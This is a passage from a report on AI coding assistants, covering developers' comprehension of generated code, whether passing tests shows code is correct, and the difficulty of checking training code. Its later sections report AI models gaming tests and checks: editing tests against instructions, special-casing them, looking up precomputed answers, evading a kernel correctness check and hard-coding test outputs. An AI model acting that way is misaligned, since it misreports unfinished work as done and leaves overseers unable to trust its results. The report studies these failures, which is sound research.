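Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used the largest system, an online shop with 234 files for the part users see and 13 for the server. The 21 students first added user registration, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. All of them then added a similar login feature without AI or web access. After each task, they sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about it. Oertel and colleagues, summarizing the results, report no major differences in comprehension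 between the groups.

### Why the results differ

The percentages below come from different tests, so only the two figures in the same row can be compared. Those for Martin-Lopez and colleagues are medians, and those for Balepur and colleagues are averages across the four kinds of question.

| Experiment | People | Subject of the test | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | own small program | 80% | 88.5% |
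| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | own website | 67% | 84% (limited chatbot) |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 | own program | 87.5% | 100% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | a new library | 50% | 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | an existing application | 48% | 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | a change to an existing system | no major difference | no major difference |

The experiments that found a clear loss tested people on something they would otherwise have written or worked out themselves. In the sports application, a complete feature took 70 to 80 lines, about 2% of the code, so writing it by hand could teach participants only about that part. Other people had written the rest, and participants had to read it to understand it whether or not they used Copilot.

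The experiments without a clear loss were the smallest. If ChatGPT had reduced comprehension in the online-shop experiment as much as the assistant did in the Trio study, a study with about ten people per group would still have missed the difference more than half the time. The two results are therefore compatible with a moderate loss, no loss, or a small gain.

The choice of comparison group probably also explains why the gap in Balepur's study was so large. All the students had some AI help, and the groups differed in who wrote the code. In the Trio study, by contrast, people with the assistant could use it however they liked, and a third of them never asked it for code.

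### Delegating and asking

In the Trio study, how people used the AI assistant mattered more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had an assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
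| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average for those without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. AI help therefore does not always leave people knowing less, and averaging both kinds of use together can hide this.

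Two studies show smaller signs of the same pattern. In the sports application, students who scored higher with Copilot switched from writing code to reviewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for those who scored lower. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, three times as much as the higher scorers. In Oertel's experiment, people who kept more of the chatbot's lines, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, were slower to find the planted errors.

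Alakmeh and colleagues divided their students into three types. Self-sufficient developers understood and made their own changes. "Understanding-gated" developers planned the change but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI, understood little, and struggled once it was gone. Because the researchers defined the types partly from the students' comprehension results, comprehension was bound to differ between the types. The difference they found is therefore not strong evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding.

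None of these researchers assigned people to a way of using AI. A programmer who already understands the problem has less reason to delegate it and will also do better on a test, so good habits may partly be a sign of ability. To separate the effects of habits and ability, an experimenter would have to randomly assign half the participants to question the assistant and half to delegate.

### What developers report

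Surveys reach many more people than experiments do, but they record opinions. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners who responded named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem. The same percentage reported significant learning benefits from AI, and some listed better comprehension of code among them. These answers are compatible, since a developer can learn a new language from a chatbot and still not understand the code it generates. But the survey cannot show whether either effect is real or how large it is, and the paper acknowledges that the answers do not establish a measurable change in developers' ability.

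Most of the people interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and some had picked up new skills. People naturally report gains when a survey asks about new abilities and losses when it asks about risks.

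In the 76 practitioner sources that Tavantzis and colleagues collected, developers describe being unable to explain code they have merged, avoiding parts of a system they no longer trust, and passing difficult work to the few colleagues who still know how it fits together. One writes that a ten-minute repair becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system. Some describe a loop in which people who understand less rely more on AI for decisions they can no longer judge, but nobody has studied whether this happens.

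These accounts are not independent, because many of them responded to Storey's first post on cognitive debt. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after that post. The researchers left out sources that only repeated Storey's position, but people who write about a problem are still more likely to have noticed it than people who don't. Storey also worked on this review and the online-shop experiment. Some practitioners disagree with the diagnosis. One argues that cognitive debt is a human problem that AI amplifies, which is close to Würsch's objection that it is simply poor engineering.

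Developers seem able to judge their own understanding to some extent. Balepur's students predicted their results fairly well. In Oertel's experiment, people rated their understanding on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with about 20% less time per error. But 18 of the 33 people who rated both programs gave their own code and the generated code the same score.

Developers' explanations are even less reliable. One of Oertel's participants said human-written code was easier to follow and gave the unseen program as an example, but a language model had written that program too. Researchers can therefore use self-reports to notice a problem and decide what to test, but not to establish how much understanding developers have lost or what caused the loss.

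### Practices that preserve understanding

Practitioners have proposed many ways to keep understanding up, and the experiments bear on some of them.

Several sources in Tavantzis and colleagues recommend that developers type out the code an agent suggests in order to learn it. This probably does little by itself. In the Trio study, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out. The typists took longer, and the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. Thinking about the code seems to help, but people can type it out without thinking about it.

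The evidence on whether asking for explanations helps is mixed. It was associated with good scores in the Trio study, but among Balepur's agent users, the six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5% on the comprehension questions, the lowest of the four prompting styles. (The article's text ranks students who copied the task's requirements into their prompts last, but its table lists them at 65.4%.) Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions, naming the elements they wanted changed, scored 74.3%. A general request such as "explain the whole project" may teach less than a specific question, or it may come from people who are already confused.

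Reading each change before accepting it looks more promising, though it may not teach as much as writing the code. Seven agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 77.7%, while six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt averaged 61.5%. The first group also scored somewhat higher on the background quiz, but still fell short of the 84% scored by the students who had written their own code.

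People can review code carefully only if there isn't too much of it. One practitioner's rule is never to generate more than they can review in a sitting, and seven of Oertel's participants said they now ask for smaller pieces of code. Balepur's agent users also understood shorter files better. Surprisingly, they understood files better when a smaller share of the lines were comments, which suggests that an agent cannot compensate for a program's length with more comments. Both results are correlations among 27 students, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

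Teams can also make understanding a condition of merging. Some practitioners want at least one person to be able to explain every generated change, including how it might fail and why the developer chose that approach. One has set up an agent to quiz the developer and block the change until the answers are good enough. Others rotate reviewers, set aside time to walk through generated code together, or don't use AI in areas such as payments and data deletion. Nobody in these sources has tested whether such rules work. Tavantzis and colleagues warn against using comprehension scores to judge individual developers, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

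Many developers may not want to follow any of this. Balepur's students knew they understood less with the agent and still preferred it, because it was quick and took little effort. One student rarely reviewed its changes, despite believing this would be harmful in the long run. That could be a reasonable choice for a small game. Eleven of Oertel's participants were similarly happier to delegate code that was simple, easy to check or not critical.

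### Code that other people wrote

Developers have long worked on code they did not write. Studies cited by Qiao and colleagues estimate that developers spend 52% to 70% of their time understanding existing code. If so, comparing generated code with a developer's own may be unfair, because the usual alternative in a large company is a colleague's code.

Participants found errors in generated code about twice as fast as in Oertel's unseen programs, which are the closest equivalent to a colleague's code in these experiments. The estimated time per error was longer for generated code than for self-written code, but only by about a sixth of the gap between self-written and unseen code. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program evidently taught participants a good deal about the code, even when they did little checking. For a small task done with a chatbot, the objection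 is largely right that developers know generated code better than most of the code they work with.

A developer who gives an agent an hour-long task takes no part in most of the decisions, and the students in Balepur's study could hardly recognise code their agent had written in less than an hour. No experiment covered here compared agent-written code with a colleague's, but the less a developer takes part, the more the result should be like code they have never seen.

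A colleague's code has an author who can answer questions, as group A did in Naur's story of the compiler. When an agent writes the code and a developer merges it without understanding it, the team may have nobody to ask. Experiments that test people one at a time cannot detect this loss, because participants never get to ask the author of the unfamiliar code a question.

The amount of code also matters. When everyone wrote at human speed, developers could get by knowing a colleague's code less well than their own. Agents produce much more code, so developers could end up with considerably more that they do not understand, even if they understand each generated line nearly as well as one they typed.

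### What nobody has measured

The longest of these experiments lasted two and a half hours, and nearly all participants worked on a system they would never see again. Developers at work come back to the same code for months. The results so far don't show whether they gradually learn an agent's code as they fix it, or whether gaps in their understanding add up until nobody can change the system safely.

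*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to elite competitions. The study measured skill at solving contest problems and did not ask users whether they understood any particular program. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover enormous numbers of people but don't show what they learn.

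Better methods are becoming available. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a procedure that combines developers' prompts, screen recordings and later explanations, and separately scores their understanding of the solution and of the process that led to it. Researchers could use something similar to find out whether developers know why their code is written as it is. The existing experiments barely test this, because most of their questions are about what the code contains or does. Someone could answer such questions about Excel's dates without knowing that Lotus 1-2-3 was the reason for the error.

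All six experiments also tested only individuals, although Storey's argument is mainly about teams. A team whose members each understand a different 80% of the code may be better off than one whose members all understand the same 90%, but individual scores would not show this.

None of the experiments took place at an AI company or used training code. Engineers at AI companies are probably more skilled than most of the participants. That should help, because Balepur's students understood their programs better if they had more background knowledge, with or without the agent. But engineers at AI companies also use much stronger models, often run several agents at once, and leave them to work for longer. A company could find out more by using Oertel's method to plant errors in copies of recently merged files and check whether engineers find them as quickly in an agent's code as in their own.

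## Whether passing the tests shows that generated code is correct

Many of the developers in these experiments accepted generated code once it passed the tests, and an engineer running several agents may have no time to do more. The code is then opaque in the sense that nobody has read it, and the team's confidence in it depends on the test suite. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined three systems that repair bugs automatically and showed that such confidence can be misleading.

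### Automatic bug repair in 2015

All three systems used generate-and-validate repair. It starts with a program that has a bug and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of it. The repair system then works through four steps:

1. It looks at which statements run during the failing test and ranks them by how likely they are to be at fault.
2. It changes a suspicious statement, for example by deleting it or replacing it with code from elsewhere in the program.
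3. It runs the whole test suite on the changed program.
4. If every test passes, it accepts the change, which researchers call a patch. Otherwise it tries another.

The best-known system was GenProg, which favored changes that passed more tests and built on them. In 2012, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, including the PHP language and libtiff, a library for image files. (Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes in behavior and not bugs, but called them all defects for simplicity.)

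Qi and colleagues applied all 414 patches that GenProg's developers had published, ran the patched programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches passed and so were plausible, and 37 of the 55 defects had no plausible patch. The researchers then studied the plausible patches and found that five were correct, giving GenProg correct repairs for two defects. The other two systems, RSRepair and AE, did about as badly. The table also includes Kali, a much simpler system that Qi and colleagues built for comparison.

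| System | Defects tried | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Many test scripts did not check the program's output, which is why systems designed to accept only patches that pass the tests had accepted so many that failed. Some scripts checked only that the program's exit code was 0. A program gives this number to the operating system when it ends, and by convention 0 means that nothing went wrong.

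Suppose a leap-year program crashes when someone types "1900 AD", and a programmer adds a test that runs it with this input. If the test checks only the exit code, it will accept this repair:

```
import sys
sys.exit(0)              # the repair
year = int(sys.argv[1])
print(year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0))
```

The program now quits before it reads the year. It prints nothing, whatever the user types, and passes every test of this kind. It would have failed a test that compared its output with the right answer, "False".

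For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, and GenProg accepted 137 patches that gave wrong outputs. The PHP tests had a subtler fault, because the script that checked their results was written in PHP and GenProg ran it on the version of PHP it had just patched. A bad patch could therefore break the checking script too, and some crashes counted as success.

Better scripts would have rejected these patches, but 104 of the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs amounted to deleting code or making a function return early. Often the test that exposed a bug was the only one that used the affected feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. In libtiff, a safety check contained a mistake, and GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole through which an attacker could run their own code. Other patches left the compression program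 gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to find out how much the more complicated systems gained from their other kinds of changes. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement, and it tries these changes on the 500 most suspicious statements. It found correct patches for as many defects as AE and for one more than GenProg. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they thought its patches were useful to programmers because the patches often point to the exact lines that need work.

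The researchers also found that better tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced one. GenProg then generated 13 new patches, all plausible but wrong. After the researchers added tests for those too, it produced no patches.

Incorrect patches also passed the tests in four widely used Java projects, so the problem was not limited to these C programs, which may have been unusually badly tested. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three repair systems, including Java versions of GenProg and Kali, on 224 bugs in the Java projects, which had about 12,000 tests between them. The systems produced 84 patches that passed all the tests, for 47 of the bugs. The researchers judged 11 patches correct,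 which repaired nine bugs, and 61 incorrect. They could not decide about the other 12 because they did not know the software well enough. The researchers had written all three systems, so they had no obvious reason to judge them harshly.

### Readable patches that were wrong

In an earlier study, which Qi and colleagues discuss, other researchers asked programmers the kinds of questions about patched code that come up in maintenance. The researchers concluded that, compared with patches written by people, GenProg's patches "can be maintained with equal accuracy and less effort". The study does not indicate whether any of the programmers thought the patches were wrong.

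Qi and colleagues point out that this result is less surprising given that most of the patches delete code, because deleting a feature leaves less to understand. The programmers could answer questions about what the code did, but to notice the error they would have needed to know what the code was supposed to do. A reader who knew why libtiff had its safety check would probably have objected to a patch that removed it.

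This also matters for the comprehension experiments, because a developer could correctly predict everything a function does and still approve it when it does the wrong thing. Oertel's participants had a task description beside the code and knew they were looking for errors, so their job was easier than that of a reviewer who receives a clear, plausible change without an exact specification.

### Why searching favors the gaps in a test suite

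Test suites that work well for programmers can fail badly for automatic methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 1,000 changes a repair system tries, one is correct, ten are wrong but happen to pass the tests, and the other 989 fail. After 500 attempts, the system has a 99.6% chance of having found a change that passes, but the chance that the first such change is correct is only 1 in 11, or about 9%.

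Now suppose a programmer who knows the software writes one change, which has an 80% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing. If it passes the same tests, the chance that it is correct is 80/81, or about 99%. In both cases, 1% of changes are wrong but pass, but a passing change is much less likely to be correct in the first case because so few of the changes the system tried were correct.

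A longer search makes the system more likely to find a change that passes the tests, but it does not make that change more likely to be correct. If the system also bases later attempts on those that scored well, as GenProg did, it can end up trying more wrong changes that come close to passing.

Developers can make correct repairs more likely by strengthening the tests or by trying better changes. Prophet, a repair system that Qi and colleagues discuss, took the second approach. It learned what successful human repairs tend to look like from a large collection of past changes in open-source projects, and gave priority to candidates that resembled them. It correctly repaired 14 of GenProg's 105 defects, seven times as many as GenProg did. The range of possible changes also mattered. Another system, SPR, could have found correct repairs for 20 of the defects, but the changes available to GenProg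 included correct repairs for only three of those 20. Prophet's result shows that the failures of 2015 were not a limit on automatic repair in general, although it left most of the defects without a correct patch.

Modern language models have learned from far more human code than Prophet had, and they can read both the bug report and the tests. Their first attempts are therefore much more likely to be correct, and passing the tests is stronger evidence of correctness for their code than it was for GenProg's. But an agent can also work out what the tests leave unchecked and try again after each failure, which makes it easier to pass them with incorrect code. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows both effects.

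### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrites neural-network operations so that they run faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into a kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its graphics processors. The system tests whether each kernel gives the same results as PyTorch and measures how fast the kernel runs. It then shows the models up to five correct kernels, arranged from slowest to fastest, asks for four new ones, and repeats the cycle.

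Lange and colleagues tested the system on the 250 tasks in the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a benchmark that checks kernels by running them on random inputs. On 186 tasks, it found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. They reported speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

Outsiders tried to confirm the speedups and could not. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that by February 24 the company had acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels. As with the PHP patches ten years earlier, the program under test could interfere with the code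 that tested it.

A search for faster code is especially likely to find such a flaw. GenProg stopped when a patch passed, but Sakana's system kept looking for faster kernels, and a kernel that skips the computation is faster than one that does it. Once such a kernel passes the correctness check, it goes to the top of the ranking, and the system gives it to the models as an example to build on.

In September, Sakana's own researchers investigated the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the flawed tasks had outputs that barely changed with the input, or outputs so small that the allowance for rounding errors could hide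 a wrong answer. Others compared the new kernel with a needlessly slow original. Some kernels exploited these flaws to get fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

A few fakes can raise an average substantially. If 197 kernels were 1.49 times as fast as the originals and three appeared to be 110 times as fast, the average would be about 3.12. So the lower figure is compatible with a system that mostly produced real, useful speedups. But anyone who chose the kernels that appeared fastest for a product would have chosen the fakes first.

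Lange and colleagues responded with a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made KernelBench, had also tightened its checks, but its *KernelBench v0.1* warns that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect. It recommends carefully inspecting any output with a high score, and suggests comparing a kernel's speed with the theoretical limits of the chip, because a kernel that seems to exceed them cannot be doing all the work. This comparison requires no understanding of the code, but it catches only extreme cases.

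Other researchers have since had to check the kernels again. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed. The meaning of Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of training code likewise depends on how much that test's correctness checks catch.

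### Models that satisfy the tests without doing the task

By mid-2025, METR had found leading models raising their scores by changing tests or scoring code, or by finding the answers used to check their work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel but wrote a program that looked up the answer the scoring system had already computed. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model gets the reward for a task without doing it.

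Even before customers use a model, training may encourage it to look for gaps in tests. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks, often rewarding them for passing tests. The US standards agency NIST notes that developers must design these tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If a model sometimes passes a training task by exploiting a gap in the tests, training makes it more likely to look for such gaps elsewhere.

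*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit tests. It changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the descriptions, so that any program that followed its description would fail. For the leap-year function, the description might state the century rule while a test expects 1900 to be a leap year. The instructions told the models to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any model that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

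OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks made impossible by changing one expected answer in the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained contest problems changed in the same way. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that detected the test and treated it as a special case. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, though the newer Claude models did so less than an older one.

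These rates describe what a model did when it had no honest way to pass. Ordinary tasks usually have one, so the rates do not mean that three quarters of GPT-5's passing code was fake. But contradictory tests also occur in real projects. When OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks, it found that tests written for one particular change can be so strict that they reject other correct solutions. An agent that has to pass such a test may make correct code worse.

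On the contest problems whose tests contradicted each other, carefully worded instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, similar wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%, but allowing the model to stop and ask for human help brought it down to 9%. That option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated the problem, but they then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Agents use tests to find their own honest mistakes, so hiding the tests loses part of that benefit.

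These models are no longer current, but researchers are still studying the behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents built on six leading models received tasks with a faulty test and could write "ABORT" instead of submitting code. Agents also still game the exit code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 submissions that an automatic rule had flagged for this. All 200 had gamed the exit code.

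### Tests that the code has never met

Developers can hide some tests from the agent and run them only when the code is finished. The agent cannot fit its code to these held-out tests, so they give a fairer estimate of how the code will behave in use. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tests to measure how much the tests an agent can see overstate the quality of large programs.

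Researchers gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The researchers' own solutions had about 1,500 lines for the parser and about 110,000 for the kernel. Each agent received a description and a set of visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests, which the agents did not see, combined those features as users would. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables and grouping the results, while a held-out test did both in one query. The description required all of these combinations, and the researchers' own solutions passed both sets of tests.

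Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had similar scores on these tests with each of three search methods, but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The gap was larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs did badly and some large ones did well.

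In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the expected result of every visible test and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher.

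Such tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote pieces of code that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the part that grouped results could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", which suggests more intent than they found. They say this database was not a deliberate exploit. Whatever the cause, the gap shows how much code looked right but was wrong, which is a problem for a team that relies on such code.

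More capable models had smaller gaps, which supports the idea that passing tests is stronger evidence when the candidates are better. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier experiment, which Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix, agents tried to speed up an isolated kernel, and the researchers then measured whether it also sped up the training of a whole model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, it was 58 points higher.

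When Zhao and colleagues added harder visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. They suggest that more tests help when an agent could have written the right program but had no signal to do so, and may backfire when the program is too hard for it.

Held-out tests can also reveal that a whole kind of test is missing. A 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in a separate project passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, although nobody had used either set to develop it. Almost all the failures involved programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test for this.

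#### Random tests

People who write held-out tests can overlook the same cases as those who wrote the visible ones. A computer can instead generate random inputs, as long as there is a source of correct answers. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, took the answers from human-written repairs of the same bugs. They generated about 4.5 million tests and ran them on 638 plausible patches from 14 repair systems.

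The random tests caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that researchers had judged wrong by reading the code. They also exposed 10 wrong patches that their own developers had judged correct. The tests mistakenly rejected six good patches, in some cases because the human repair was itself imperfect. Reading the code was not always reliable either. Three repair systems had produced the same patch for one bug, but one system's developers had judged it correct, another's had judged it wrong, and the third's were undecided. Ye and colleagues discussed the patch with two of the three teams, who eventually agreed that it was correct.

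Random tests that catch 72% of wrong programs are useful, but how much they help depends on how many wrong programs the search produces for each correct one. In the invented example, they would reduce the number of wrong changes that pass from ten to 2.8. The chance that a passing change is correct would rise from 9% to about 26%, so most passing changes would still be wrong. For the programmer's change, the chance would rise from about 99% to 99.7%.

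The method also requires a trustworthy program to compare with, which developers usually don't have when they ask for something new. They do have one when they ask an agent to make existing code faster, as with the CUDA kernels.

How much held-out tests add depends on the failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents contest problems in an environment where they could easily copy the expected answers or edit the tests. An AI judge that read the submissions was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. This is consistent with SpecBench, because copied answers are easy to recognize in a short program, while a database can look reasonable even when its parts do not work together.

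In automatic repair, patches that pass the tests can still be wrong. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, trained a classifier to separate correct from incorrect patches among such patches. It classified about 88% of 2,274 patches correctly. That is good enough to decide which patches a developer should look at first, but the classifier would still misjudge roughly one in nine.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

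Tests also leave out things that matter to the people who maintain the code. METR (2026) had four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool) review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench tasks. Nearly all of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

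Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The agents' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

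The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the bug or broke something else, so the code was wrong despite passing the tests. They rejected others for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Such code may be correct, but it can make later changes harder. So fewer passing changes were wrong than were rejected. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

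Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found an acceptable change for only one bug. On these tasks, failing the tests was strong evidence against a change, much stronger than the evidence that passing them gave in its favor.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. On the other hand, the tasks were small (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), and the maintainers waived their usual requirement to write tests. METR adds that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code, so the same change might be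 judged differently in a few years.

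## Why code that builds AI systems is harder to check than other code

The maintainers in METR's review could read a change and judge whether it fixed the bug. Engineers reviewing training code often can't judge a change by reading it, because it affects a model that hasn't been trained yet. They can usually understand the code itself, but they may not know why a number has a particular value or how a line will affect the finished model.

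### Faults that do not cause a crash

A mistake in training code is harder to notice than one in payroll software, which eventually gives someone the wrong pay. The training mistake may only make the model slightly worse, and nobody knows how good the model would have been without it. Training can also make the mistake harder to detect, because it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and so partly compensates for errors elsewhere.

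Jozefowicz and colleagues drew attention to a fault of this kind in the way most programmers set up the LSTM. At each step, an LSTM updates its memory, c:

```
f     = sigm(Wxf·x + Whf·h + bf)
c_new = f ⊙ c  +  new content
```

The forget gate, f, is the fraction of each number in the memory that the network keeps. Programmers usually started training with small random weights, which made the sum inside the brackets close to 0. Since sigm(0) = 0.5, the gate kept about half of each number at each step. The signal that adjusts the weights travels back through the same gate, so it is also roughly halved at each step. Over 20 steps it shrinks to about 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or one millionth, of its original strength, so at first the network can hardly learn that an input from 20 steps earlier matters now.

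The remedy is to start bf at 1. The gate then opens to sigm(1), about 0.73, and 0.73<sup>20</sup> is about 0.002, so about 0.2% of the signal gets through, roughly 2,000 times as much as before. Starting bf at 2, which Jozefowicz and colleagues also suggest, leaves about 8%. These figures apply only to the start of training. The network can learn to open the gate further, which is probably why LSTMs with the poor setting worked well enough for people to keep using it.

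In Python, the difference might be `bf = zeros(n)` versus `bf = ones(n)`. Both versions run, reduce the loss, and match the LSTM's equations, which do not specify starting values. A reviewer who didn't know the reason for the ones might change them to zeros to match the other settings.

The table gives the best accuracy on each task of the 2015 search.

| Task | LSTM | LSTM with bf = 1 | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
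| Arithmetic | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.896 |
| XML | 0.425 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.0891 | 0.0895 | 0.0907 |

On arithmetic, changing one number, the initial forget-gate bias, moved the LSTM from just behind the GRU to just ahead of it. The change closed a little over half of the gap on XML and about a quarter on the Penn Treebank, so the claim in Jozefowicz and colleagues' abstract that it "closes the gap" is too strong for those two tasks. Still, anyone who compared the designs on arithmetic with the usual setting would have ranked them the wrong way round. Jozefowicz and colleagues warn that a researcher could even conclude that LSTMs cannot learn long-range connections. The paper that introduced the forget gate had described the fix in 2000, but many practitioners did not know about it.

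Other small choices can matter more. The best LSTM that Melis and colleagues trained in 2017 used one table of numbers both to represent the words it read and to predict the next word. When they gave it two separate tables, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2, worse than the 62.4 of Zoph and Le's machine-designed cell. If a programmer had left out this sharing, the program would still have worked, but the machine-designed cell would have looked like the better design.

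Random variation between training runs can hide small faults. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with the same settings and found that chance alone shifted the perplexity by about 0.4. Most of that variation remained even when they used the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Computers round the result of each addition, and a graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order, so tiny differences arise and grow during training. Scoring the finished model on 64 stretches of text at once, as in training, instead of one at a time also made the perplexity 0.3 worse. An engineer who saw a change of 0.3 after a single run could not tell whether a fault, the scoring method or chance had caused it.

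Much training code is easier to check than the forget-gate setting. When an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, engineers knew at once that something was wrong. Engineers can also check some parts against a known answer. Karpathy's *microgpt* should start with a loss near 3.3, so a version that starts at 5 contains a mistake, and an engineer can compare the output of a fast matrix-multiplication kernel with that of a slow, simple one. Neither check would expose the forget-gate setting, because its only fault is that another setting trains better models.

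### Correct code that produces a faulty model

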